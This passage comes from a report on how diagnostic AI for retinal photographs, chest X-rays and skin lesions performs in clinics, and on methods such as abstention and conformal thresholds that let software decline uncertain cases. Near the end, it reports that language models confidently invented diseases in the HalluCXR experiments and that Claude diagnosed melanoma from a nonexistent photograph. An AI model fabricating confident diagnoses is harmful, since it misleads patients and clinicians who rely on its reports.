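The forecast was most clearly wrong about the share of patients who would get a result. In the trial, the software rejected the photographs of 4% of the participants who had a complete expert grading. In Karlsburg, 571 of the 1,716 patients, or 33%, got no result. Staff could get no photographs of 98 of them and only an incomplete set for another 35, and the software rejected the photographs of the remaining 438.

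Patients without a result were more likely to be ill. From the study's percentages, 130 of the 571 had more than mild retinopathy (23%), compared with 183 of the 1,145 with a result (16%). The sensitivity for the whole group depends on what happens to those 130 patients:

| Treatment of diseased patients without a result | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 165 of 183 (90%) |
| Count them as missed | 165 of 313 (53%) |
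| Refer them all, and assume they attend | 295 of 313 (94%) |

Poschkamp and colleagues report the first two figures. Other studies treat unreadable images differently, so their headline results are hard to compare. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, from Liberia in September 2026, excludes unreadable images from its accuracy figures. An Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, counts patients with unreadable images as positive because they should be referred under national guidelines.

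The third row of the table is closest to the intended use of the device, but used that way in Karlsburg, the device would have sent 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist, most of them because the software had given no answer. The figures in that row also assume that all 900 would go.

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which patients get no result. They studied 875 patients at the same hospital in 2020 and 2021, so the two studies overlap and don't independently confirm each other. Patients with a result averaged 46 years old, compared with 61 for those whose photographs were rejected and 64 for those without a full set of photographs. Small pupils and cataracts caused many of the failures. Staff could get no images of 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5%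 of all patients.

Unreadable images may not be linked with disease everywhere. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* checked the records of 799 people in an American programme for Native patients. All had unreadable images and then a full eye examination within a year. It found that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them.

Much of the drop in coverage was predictable from the trial's data. The Karlsburg studies used no eye drops, which almost a quarter of the trial's participants had needed. Hunfeld and colleagues also barred staff from retaking photographs once they had sent them to the software, and the software classified 63.4% of their patients. In the trial, 64.7% of participants got a result on the first attempt. The close match may be partly luck, since the patients were so different, but a clinic planning to work without drops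 or retakes had little reason to expect 96% coverage.

Results also depend on who takes the photographs. One nurse in Karlsburg failed to get any image from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. On a medical student's first day, the software rejected 46.9% of the photographs, and by the fourth day it rejected none. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, the rejection rate rose to 18.8%. A trial with newly trained staff includes some of this variation, but a clinic can't use it to predict the effect of its own staff turnover.

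### Other retinal products

A program can report a high share of readable photographs because it fails to reject unreadable ones. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested RetinaLyze, a program its maker supplied free, in ten Danish general practices for *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*. The program accepted every photograph, but two specialists in image quality judged 18.6% of them unreadable.

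The program found 14 of the 19 eyes with any retinopathy, a sensitivity of 73.7%. Because there were so few cases, the confidence interval runs from 51% to 88%. Leaving out the poor photographs raised the sensitivity to 80%. IDx-DR's rejections in Karlsburg were inconvenient, but staff knew which patients still needed an examination. The Danish practices could have sent people home with an all-clear based on a photograph that experts would have refused to read.

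*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study from India, also shows the risk of relying on one overall figure. The software it tested found 78.9% of referable retinopathy but only 26.5% of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that threatens sight.

RetCAD's results also varied by site. Its sensitivity for referable disease was 89.4% in Poznań and 70.4% in Karlsburg, where it missed 80 patients with moderate or severe disease at the manufacturer's standard cut-off. The two studies used slightly different versions of RetCAD and different reference standards.

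More recent trials predict better performance than the IDx-DR trial did. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS, an FDA-cleared system that needs one photograph of each eye. Sensitivity was 93%, 92% and 93% in the three studies, specificity was between 89% and 94%, and over 99% of patients got a result. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker. The paper describes more than 1,200 patients, but the 317 in the second study had also taken part in the first, so the studies included about 900 different people.

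Dvey-Aharon and colleagues conclude that AEYE-DS is more sensitive than IDx-DR, but the difference could easily be chance. In their first study, which used the same camera as the IDx-DR trial, the interval for sensitivity was 83% to 97%, compared with 82% to 91% for IDx-DR. AEYE-DS seems to have a real advantage in coverage, although only use in ordinary clinics will show whether that advantage lasts.

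In a smaller part of the AEYE-DS research, newly trained staff photographed about 20 people repeatedly. When the same person operated the camera, the software gave the same answer 98% to 99% of the time. This consistency is desirable, but if the software misses disease in one photograph, it will probably miss it again in a second taken the same day.

A trial's results depend on the camera as well as the software. The maker of IDx-DR later adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera, which captures a smaller area of the retina with less contrast, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work on a competing product, report that the handheld version has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%. A clinic that bought this version based on the 2018 trial would have expected about a third fewer missed cases than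 it got.

Some products have had larger evaluations. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt, another autonomous system, found 95.7% of referable retinopathy across 30,405 screening episodes in the English national programme. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease in a Thai programme with 7,651 patients. Evaluations of this size can begin to measure errors that are too rare to measure in a trial of 900 people.

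Autonomous systems have been on the American market for eight years, but their use there has produced less evidence than that might suggest. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that the first two systems account for less than 0.1% of diabetic eye screening in the United States, while *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the maker's statement that IDx-DR is in more than 1,000 clinics. Both figures could be true if most of those clinics rarely use it.

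### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink signs off normal chest X-rays in the European Union. Its sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that it leaves for a radiologist. Its specificity is the share of normal X-rays that it clears, which determines how much work it saves. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, found that studies of this kind of software report sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%.

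Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 4,000 are abnormal, and the software's sensitivity is 99%. The software wrongly clears 40 abnormal X-rays, whatever its specificity. At a specificity of 28%, it also clears 1,680 normal X-rays, so it handles about 17% of the hospital's X-rays and 2.3% of its normal reports are wrong. At 67%, it clears 4,020 normal X-rays, so it handles about 41% of the total and 1% of its normal reports are wrong.

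Whether those 40 misses matter depends on what counts as abnormal. Plesner, Müller and colleagues' 2023 study of autonomous reporting, which Nash and colleagues cite, counted an X-ray as abnormal if it showed any abnormality, even a long-standing change or a variation in anatomy, so clearing an X-ray with an old, harmless scar would be a miss. But the misses could also be far more serious. If 80 of the 4,000 abnormal X-rays showed an early cancer, the software could miss half of those cancers and still have a sensitivity of 99%.

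Results for particular findings show that this concern is realistic, although they come from other products. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a program for emergency patients found only 33.3% of lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes cancer. It found every collapsed lung, but only 0.38% of the patients had one. At that rate, 1,000 X-rays would include about four collapsed lungs, and a program that usually misses half of them could still find all four by chance.

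*Beyond autonomy*, a commentary from April 2026, says that ChestLink has a sensitivity of 99.9% and automatically reports 36.4% of normal X-rays. The commentary gives neither a confidence interval nor the number of patients, so these figures alone can't support a forecast. A sensitivity of 99.9% means that 1 in 1,000 abnormal X-rays is missed. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is no higher than that would take about 3,000 abnormal X-rays with no misses.

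Software designed to find disease may not be good at ruling it out. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* tested a Lunit product that scores X-rays from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. The product wasn't designed to identify normal X-rays, so the researchers calculated a "normality" score by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. An X-ray with an abnormality outside those ten could therefore score as very normal.

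There is less evidence from ordinary use for chest X-rays than for retinas. Nash and colleagues report no outcomes for patients whom ChestLink has cleared since its approval. British hospitals can't supply any, because UK radiation rules require a person to sign each report. Even an accurate report could mislead. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A study that scores the software against the X-ray alone would count the normal report as correct.

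### Skin lesions

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of suspicious moles and other skin lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported on its use at two NHS hospitals, which saw 14,500 cases between July 2021 and October 2022. Among 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, the two versions of the software in use had a sensitivity for melanoma of between 95% and 100%. The paper lists Skin Analytics among its authors' affiliations, as does *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024), a study of DERM in a British service that assesses skin lesions remotely.

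This is more evidence from use than most products have, and the result is encouraging. But sensitivity depends only on the lesions that were melanomas, so the total number of lesions overstates the evidence for it. For example, detecting all of 60 melanomas would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 5%.

Limiting the analysis to confirmed outcomes can also make a system look better than it is if doctors confirm flagged lesions more often than cleared ones. In a made-up example, software flags 95 of 100 melanomas, and biopsies confirm all 95. Of the five it cleared, only one gets a biopsy during the study. The researchers would count 96 melanomas and report a sensitivity of 99%, when the true figure is 95%.

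Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title, point out that the company changed the algorithm partway through data collection. The evidence for each version therefore comes from only some of the patients, and the older version's results aren't a direct test of the newer one.

Researchers also disagree about what the results show. Thomas and colleagues call the sensitivity very high, while *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, cites the same study as an example of performance getting worse after release. Both could be accurate, because a result can be high and still be lower than an earlier one. In *Response*, their reply to the commentary, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) acknowledge growing evidence that medical AI can do worse in use than in trials.

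### How serious the misses are

Most of the recorded misses by retinal software were among the milder cases that needed referral. In the IDx-DR trial, only one of the 25 patients the software missed had sight-threatening disease according to the photographs. Retinal scans showed that some patients had swelling that readers couldn't see in the photographs. With these patients included, the software missed 4 of 51 sight-threatening cases.

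*Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a study of Indigenous Australians, examined each of the eight cases of sight-threatening disease that its software failed to recognise. The software still classed seven of them as more than mild, so those patients would have been referred, though less urgently. A retina specialist who read the same photographs made the same mistake in seven of the eight cases.

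This suggests that the software mostly failed on cases that are hard for people too. Such misses are easier to accept than failures on obvious disease, but they also mean that a specialist looking at the same photographs would have caught few of them. The study had only eight serious misses, and this pattern might not hold for chest X-rays or skin lesions.

### Expert, average clinician or no examination

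The reference standard in the IDx-DR trial was grading by three expert readers with professional photographs, which is much better than the care most patients get. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined eyes in the ordinary way and found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that the same grading scale identified. The system's sensitivity of 87% looks good compared with those results, even though it is poor compared with the expert readers.

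Experts don't always agree on the right answer. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three ophthalmologists gave the same grade to only 58% of eyes.

Comparing sensitivity alone favours whichever reader raises more alarms. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* compared software with two radiologists on 500 X-rays, using a senior radiologist's reading as the standard. The software found 96.9% of abnormalities and the radiologists found 80.6% and 82.9%, but its specificity was 63.9% and theirs was over 93%. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger standard that included CT scans. A Siemens program detected 83% of lung lesions, against 52% in the hospital's written reports, but it also raised more false alarms.

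A fairer comparison counts everything that would happen to the same group of patients. In Karlsburg, an ophthalmologist also read the photographs that the software had received. The table assumes that each would refer every patient without a readable photograph:

| 1,716 patients, 313 with more than mild retinopathy | IDx-DR | Ophthalmologist reading photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients referred | 295 | 271 |
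| Diseased patients cleared | 18 | 42 |
| Cleared patients with severe disease | 2 | 4 |
| Total referrals | 900 | 656 |

The software would have sent 24 more diseased patients to a specialist, but it would also have made 244 more referrals, or about ten for each extra patient found. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many appointments the local ophthalmologists have and on the software's cut-off, which the maker could set differently.

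Without the software, though, many patients would have no eye examination at all. Abràmoff and colleagues say that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as recommended. The ACCESS trial randomly assigned young people with diabetes to autonomous screening during a diabetes appointment or to an ordinary referral. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist* reports that 100% of the first group had an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of those with an abnormal result from the software, 64% later saw an eye specialist.

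These figures allow a rough comparison, assuming the software is as sensitive as it was for adults in the IDx-DR trial. Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease. With an ordinary referral, 220 of them see a specialist, who finds at most 220 cases. The software misses 13% of cases, so it flags about 870 of the 1,000. If 64% of those attend, about 557 see a specialist, which is more than twice as many as with an ordinary referral.

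The ordinary referral would do better if more than about 56% of patients attended. That threshold falls if fewer of the flagged patients follow up. In an American study, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, 35.5% of patients attended a follow-up appointment within three months when IDx-DR assisted human graders, compared with 12% without the software. If only 35.5% of the flagged patients in the example attended, about 309 would reach a specialist, and an ordinary referral would match that if 31% of patients attended.

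Delay can matter in the same way as non-attendance. Nash and colleagues estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Without an automatic report, those patients wait over a month for a radiologist's report, and some may have a cancer that grows in the meantime. Nash and colleagues still propose that autonomous software should at least meet the professional standards for people who report chest X-rays.

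Patients in the same screening programme can have quite different alternatives. Someone who hasn't had an eye examination for ten years gains a good deal from software with a sensitivity of 87%. But someone who stops seeing an ophthalmologist every year because the family doctor now offers a quick photograph may be worse off, since the software tests only for diabetic eye disease and an ophthalmologist looks for other diseases too. In the Danish study, specialists noted other eye findings in 96 of the 183 patients, including signs of glaucoma and cataract. In the IDx-DR trial, 6 of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, received a negative result. A patient could easily take such a result to mean that her eyes were healthy.

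## Letting the system decline uncertain cases

A trial can estimate how many patients a system will misdiagnose, but not which ones. But most diagnostic software produces a score for each case that often indicates how likely the output is to be wrong. In an approach researchers call abstention, a clinic can use this score to let the software decide the clear cases and pass the others to a clinician or another test.

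### Coverage, errors and calibration

The imaginary clinic described earlier had 1,000 patients, and the best possible rule for telling disease A from disease B made 51 errors. Thirty of those errors were among the 100 patients with ambiguous readings. The table shows what happens if the software declines some of the patients:

| Patients the software decides | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
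| Everyone | 100% | 51 | 5.1% |
| Everyone except the ambiguous patients | 90% | 21 | 2.3% |
| Only patients with readings typical of A | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. Declining the first 100 patients removes 30 errors, but declining the next 300 removes only 15 more. A maker can often reach a very low error rate by declining enough cases, so an error rate means little without the coverage.

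The 100 ambiguous patients still need a diagnosis, and passing them to a doctor helps only if she has information that the software lacks.

To choose a threshold, the clinic needs to know what the scores mean. A score $s$ that gives a probability of disease is well calibrated, as explained earlier, if the disease turns out to be as common as the score indicates. In symbols, for every probability $p$:

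$$P(\text{disease}\mid s=p)=p$$

Suppose the software estimates its chance of error at 1% for patients typical of A, 30% for ambiguous patients and 5% for patients typical of B. If those estimates are right, the clinic can calculate the table's entire error column before anyone checks any diagnoses.

Even a well-calibrated program needs scores that tend to show lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones if it is to choose which cases to decline. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to decline one case and not another. A badly calibrated program can still be useful if its scores separate wrong answers from right ones in this way, but the clinic then has to find the error rate at each threshold by testing.

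The software can also lose its calibration when the mix of patients changes. Of the ambiguous patients, 30% had B. If B became twice as common relative to A, about 46% of patients with the same readings would have B, but the software would still report 30%.

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) note in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that neural networks tend to be overconfident, assigning too high a probability to their own answers. Correct answers still tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, so these probabilities are a reasonable starting point for deciding which cases to decline. Researchers haven't agreed on the best way to calculate them.

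Even a good method can leave many cases undecided. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022) describes software that used health records to identify patients with other serious illnesses. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.70 when it decided every case. To reach 0.82, the software had to decline to decide for 54% of patients with one method of abstention and 49% with another.

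### Clearing normal X-rays with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold that limits errors even if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose a hospital wants software to clear normal chest X-rays, but to clear no more than 1% of the diseased patients. The software gives each X-ray an abnormality score. The hospital then does the following:

1. It collects X-rays from 999 patients known to have disease, none of which the maker used in training.
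2. It runs the software on them and ranks the scores from lowest to highest.
3. It sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.
4. From then on, the software clears any X-ray that scores below the threshold and sends the others to a radiologist.

The chance that the software clears a new diseased patient from the same population is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 999 X-rays and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order.

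The proof relies on exchangeability, which makes the new X-ray equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores (breaking ties at random). It can score below the threshold only if it is one of the ten lowest, and the chance of that is 10/1,000.

With $n$ diseased X-rays and a threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, the limit becomes:

$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}$$

A hospital therefore needs at least 99 diseased X-rays to guarantee a miss rate of 1%, and at least 999 to guarantee 0.1%.

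The 1% is an average over the sets of 999 X-rays that the hospital might have collected. The miss rate for the threshold from any one set is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%, and exceeds 1% nearly half the time. If the hospital uses the fifth-lowest score as the threshold instead of the tenth-lowest, there is about a 97% chance that the true miss rate is 1% or less, but the software will clear fewer normal X-rays.

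The proof doesn't depend on how the software works, so it applies even to useless software. In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, software with a miss rate of 1% cleared 40 of the 4,000 abnormal ones. A good program might also clear 2,400 of the 6,000 normal ones, so about 1.6% of its all-clears would be wrong. A program that assigned scores at random would also satisfy the guarantee, but it would clear only about 60 normal X-rays, so 40% of its all-clears would be wrong.

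### Who the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to diseased patients as a whole and can hide a group for whom the software works badly. Suppose 5% of the diseased patients have an unusual form of the disease, and the software misses 15% of them. The overall miss rate is still 1% if it misses about 0.26% of the others:

$$0.05\times15\%+0.95\times0.26\%\approx1\%$$

Of the 4,000 patients with abnormal X-rays, 200 belong to the small group, and the software misses 30 of them. It misses 10 of the other 3,800.

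*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports a similar result from testing the method on photographs of seven skin conditions. The study used the more common version of conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible diagnoses, such as "mole or melanoma", that must contain the right one with a chosen probability. The technical literature calls this probability "coverage", but "inclusion rate" is clearer here because "coverage" could be mistaken for the share of cases the software decides itself.

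The overall inclusion rate met the target. But it was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common and least dangerous diagnosis, and below it for every other condition, including melanoma.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. The forecasts were ranges meant to contain patients' later measurements at a guaranteed rate. They met that rate on average, but not for patients at high risk. In a second dataset, one of the models did even worse for carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

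Setting a separate threshold for each group could fix this, but it would take far more data. Among the 999 diseased X-rays, only about 50 would come from a group that makes up 5% of patients. With 50 X-rays, the best possible guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. A 1% guarantee takes 99 X-rays from that group, so the hospital would need nearly 2,000 diseased X-rays in total. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a developer with that many extra cases might do better to use them to improve the model.

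It would also have to know which groups matter. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need labels for sensitive characteristics. The paper also tested the more extreme approach of adjusting the calibration for each patient. This sometimes helped the neglected groups, but it often made the sets of diagnoses much larger, and the results varied more with the random seed and how the researchers divided the data.

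Another mistake is to treat the conformal guarantee as a guarantee about the cases the software decides. Suppose software has to answer a yes-or-no question with an inclusion rate of 90%. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways it could meet the target:

| | Single correct answer | Single wrong answer | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First way | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second way | 0% | 10% | 90% |

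If a hospital let the software act whenever it gave a single answer, one in nine of its decisions would be wrong in the first case and all of them would be wrong in the second. In practice, single answers are usually more accurate than average, but the conformal method doesn't guarantee this.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification instead, which directly limits the errors among the cases that the software accepts. The hospital picks a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that:

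$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\ge1-\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate. The hospital also chooses how sure it wants to be that the threshold meets this condition. This approach also needs a lot of data, because a strict threshold leaves few cases to test it on. If only 60 cases remain and the software gets them all right, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. In the researchers' tests, the accuracy they could guarantee rose as the software declined more cases, then fell when too few were left.

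### Calibrating again at each hospital

Exchangeability fails if the new patients differ from those in the calibration set. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics. The inclusion rate met the target on new images from those clinics but fell short on images from two others. After the researchers recalibrated the method with 1,000 images from the two other clinics, the rate met the target there too.

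They also kept the clinics the same and changed only the proportion of images with tumours, which broke the guarantee. The X-ray threshold, by contrast, uses only diseased patients, so its miss rate isn't affected by a change in prevalence alone, though it is affected by a change in the kinds of disease. If the unusual group grew from 5% to 20% of diseased patients, the miss rate would rise from 1% to about 3.2%, even if the software treated both groups the same way as before.

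*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this problem and reviews a partial remedy, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the patients in the new setting. Choosing the weights requires knowing how those patients differ from the calibration cases, and a hospital may not know this.

The size of the failure can be hard to foresee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study of tabular data, not medical images, set a target inclusion rate of 90%. Rates ranged from about 84% to 99.9% on validation data and from 12% to 100% after the data changed, and good validation results did not predict which tasks would fail. A method that kept adjusting itself restored the average rate, but its answers became much less informative.

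Hospitals can also adjust a threshold based on what they observe in practice. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a study at 12 screening sites in London, where the AI ran without affecting the women's care. Researchers monitored how many women it would have recalled for further tests and adjusted its threshold accordingly. A recall rate is available quickly, but it can't show missed cancers, because it would look normal even if the AI recalled the right number of women and half of them were the wrong ones.

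### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

Some software tries to detect inputs unlike those in its training data and declines them. In the COVID-19 case study, two standard detectors flagged a change in the data for every task, including those where the conformal method still worked well. A clinic that stopped using its software after each such alarm would often stop unnecessarily. Detectors can also miss subtle changes in how a hospital takes X-rays, even when those changes reduce accuracy.

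Narrow products can use more explicit checks. Jia and colleagues describe COBIx, a program that examines biopsies of the large bowel. It first excludes slides that are folded or out of focus, that contain tissue from the small bowel or anus, or that have too little tissue to support a diagnosis. A pathologist examines the excluded slides. These checks work because the developers could define a valid slide in advance, which is much harder to do for a conversation with a patient.

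A system can also use several separately trained models and decline the cases on which they disagree. D'Amour's experiments showed that retrained networks can behave very differently under new conditions, so disagreement may be a sign that the training data didn't determine the answer. Suppose two models each miss 1% of diseased patients, and the software clears an X-ray only if both models clear it. The software misses 1 in 10,000 diseased patients if the models' mistakes are independent, but still misses 1 in 100 if they make the same mistakes. Models trained on the same data often share mistakes.

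The miss rate also depends on how the models are combined, and it could be as high as 2% if either model could clear an X-ray by itself. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) proves this bound in general form, showing that the error limits of two conformal methods add up when a diagnosis has to pass both. It also warns that the inclusion rate can fall below the target in practice, especially when the calibration method makes poor use of limited data.

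The evidence is mixed on whether groups of models justify the extra work. Mehrtens and colleagues used single networks in their experiments because earlier comparisons, including their own on tissue images, had found that more elaborate methods didn't consistently outperform the confidence of one network.

### Confident errors

Abstention prevents an error only if the model's score for that case is uncertain. In the COVID-19 X-ray study described earlier, a marker copied from a positive image multiplied the model's estimated odds of infection by about a million, which would raise a probability of 1% to 99.99%. Software that declined every case between 5% and 95% would still report a patient with that score as infected.

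Shortcuts often produce confident errors, because a model that relies on a marker instead of the lungs may be just as confident when the marker is misleading. Similarly, a model that has learned to classify patients without chest drains as healthy may confidently miss a collapsed lung that has not been drained. Raising the confidence threshold would send more ordinary doubtful cases to radiologists but might leave the dangerous ones with the software.

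A language model's stated confidence, whether in words or numbers, can be badly wrong. A rule that accepted only highly confident answers would have accepted the diseases that models invented in the HalluCXR experiments.

Vohra's experiment with missing images suggests that it is also unreliable to ask the model the same question several times and decline if the answers differ. Claude diagnosed melanoma from a nonexistent photograph 94% of the time, so three answers in a row would all be melanoma about 83% of the time. The check would have worked better on Claude's diagnosis of sarcoidosis, which it gave 43% of the time, because three answers in a row would all have been sarcoidosis only about 8% of the time.

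Abstention mostly removes errors caused by ambiguous information or borderline disease. It is much less effective against faults in what the model has learned, which testers have to find by other means, such as auditing subgroups or changing one feature of an image. Once testers know about a fault, they can add a rule to decline the cases it affects. Jia and colleagues mention a prostate cancer program that had trouble with several uncommon forms of the disease. They suggest that if a program is known to get a type of case wrong, those cases should go to a clinician, however confident the program is.

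### Learning when a clinician would do better

A fixed threshold doesn't depend on who receives the declined cases. If the software is unsure about an image but radiologists do even worse on similar images, passing it on makes the result worse. CoDoC, developed mostly by researchers at Google, was an early attempt to address this problem in medicine. It is a small additional program that uses the diagnostic software's score to choose between the software's answer and a clinician's. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it, and Nature Medicine published the final version of the paper in 2023.

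CoDoC learns from past cases for which the hospital has the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It aims for the highest weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with a weight $\lambda$ on sensitivity. It follows that CoDoC should pass on a case with score $z$ if:

$$\lambda f_D(z)\,[c_D(z)-a(z)]+(1-\lambda)f_H(z)\,[a(z)-c_H(z)]>0$$

Here $f_D(z)$ and $f_H(z)$ are how common the score $z$ is among diseased and healthy patients, and $c_D(z)$ and $c_H(z)$ are how often clinicians flag diseased and healthy patients with that score. $a(z)$ is 1 if the software would flag the case and 0 if it would clear it.

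For example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. The software would clear everyone in one band of scores, which contains 10 women with cancer and 990 without. Clinicians would find 6 of these cancers and wrongly recall 50 healthy women. Sending the band to clinicians would therefore raise sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lower specificity by about 0.5, so CoDoC would do so if it weighted the two equally. If clinicians would find only one of the cancers and wrongly recall 150 women, CoDoC would leave the band to the software. The rule does not account for the clinicians' time.

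Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. With CoDoC, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Sensitivity was about 68% with or without CoDoC, counting all cancers found within 39 months. Both approaches therefore missed about a third of the cancers, although some may not have been visible at the time.

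The software declined more cases from women over 70, for whom it was less accurate than the readers, even though CoDoC had no information about age. A score can therefore sometimes identify a group for whom the software performs poorly, even when nobody has labelled that group.

CoDoC also helped when the researchers used the mammography software on an American population that the software had not been trained for. The software's accuracy fell, but CoDoC still did better than either the software or the radiologists alone. The researchers had first recalibrated CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, so the result doesn't show how it would perform in a new population without that step.

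For tuberculosis, the researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial products on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity for three of the products without losing sensitivity, but it didn't help the two most accurate ones. To see whether any rule based on the score could have helped those two, the researchers allowed CoDoC to use up to ten separate score bands and even to train on the test cases. The results were still close to those of the software alone, so the two products' scores were almost useless for predicting when a radiologist would do better.

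All these results came from simulations with old readings. They don't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases that software had declined.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applied a similar idea to scarring of the liver. The model was better than radiologists at recognising early scarring, but worse at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. With the combined system, radiologists had 74% to 92% fewer scans to assess. The system also performed satisfactorily on two sets of scans from outside the original data.

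Jia and colleagues object that CoDoC treats all decisions alike. A confident finding of cancer has much larger consequences than a confident finding of normal tissue, so they think a person should be involved in the first even if the software is almost certainly right. They propose that software decide some cases alone, leave others entirely to a clinician, and show its answer to the clinician for the rest. For COBIx, this could mean reporting some normal biopsies automatically while a pathologist reviews the abnormal ones. Between 30% and 40% of large-bowel biopsies are normal, so this would save a good deal of work. But it would not prevent the software from confidently missing disease in the cases it decides alone.

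### Photographs too poor to read

Clinics use image-quality checks more than any other form of abstention. Published results include some checks that were far too strict and others that were far too lenient.

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed photographs from 4,537 of the more than 600,000 people screened by a Google system. The software rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while specialist graders considered only 13.1% unreadable, so it rejected at least 351 that the graders could read. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients.

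The developers had chosen a strict quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy. The system referred patients with unreadable photographs as well as those with signs of disease, and it referred all 146 patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy. With that number of patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. The researchers also left out photographs on which the graders couldn't agree, which may have excluded some of the hardest cases.

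The software in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* had the opposite fault. Of 686 eyes, graders considered 50 unreadable, but the software accepted 46 of those. Cataracts, which cloud the lens and can hide the retina, were present in 21 of the 50. As in the Danish practices, a patient could have received an all-clear based on a photograph that graders considered unreadable.

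Rejection rates vary widely between clinics. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) reviewed studies in which 3% to 24% of images were unreadable. In another study, the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%, and using the software increased referrals by 72%. By contrast, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that 1,992 of 1,996 photographs were readable in an established programme that used the same camera and lighting for everyone.

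### What declining cost in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tested its screening system there. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

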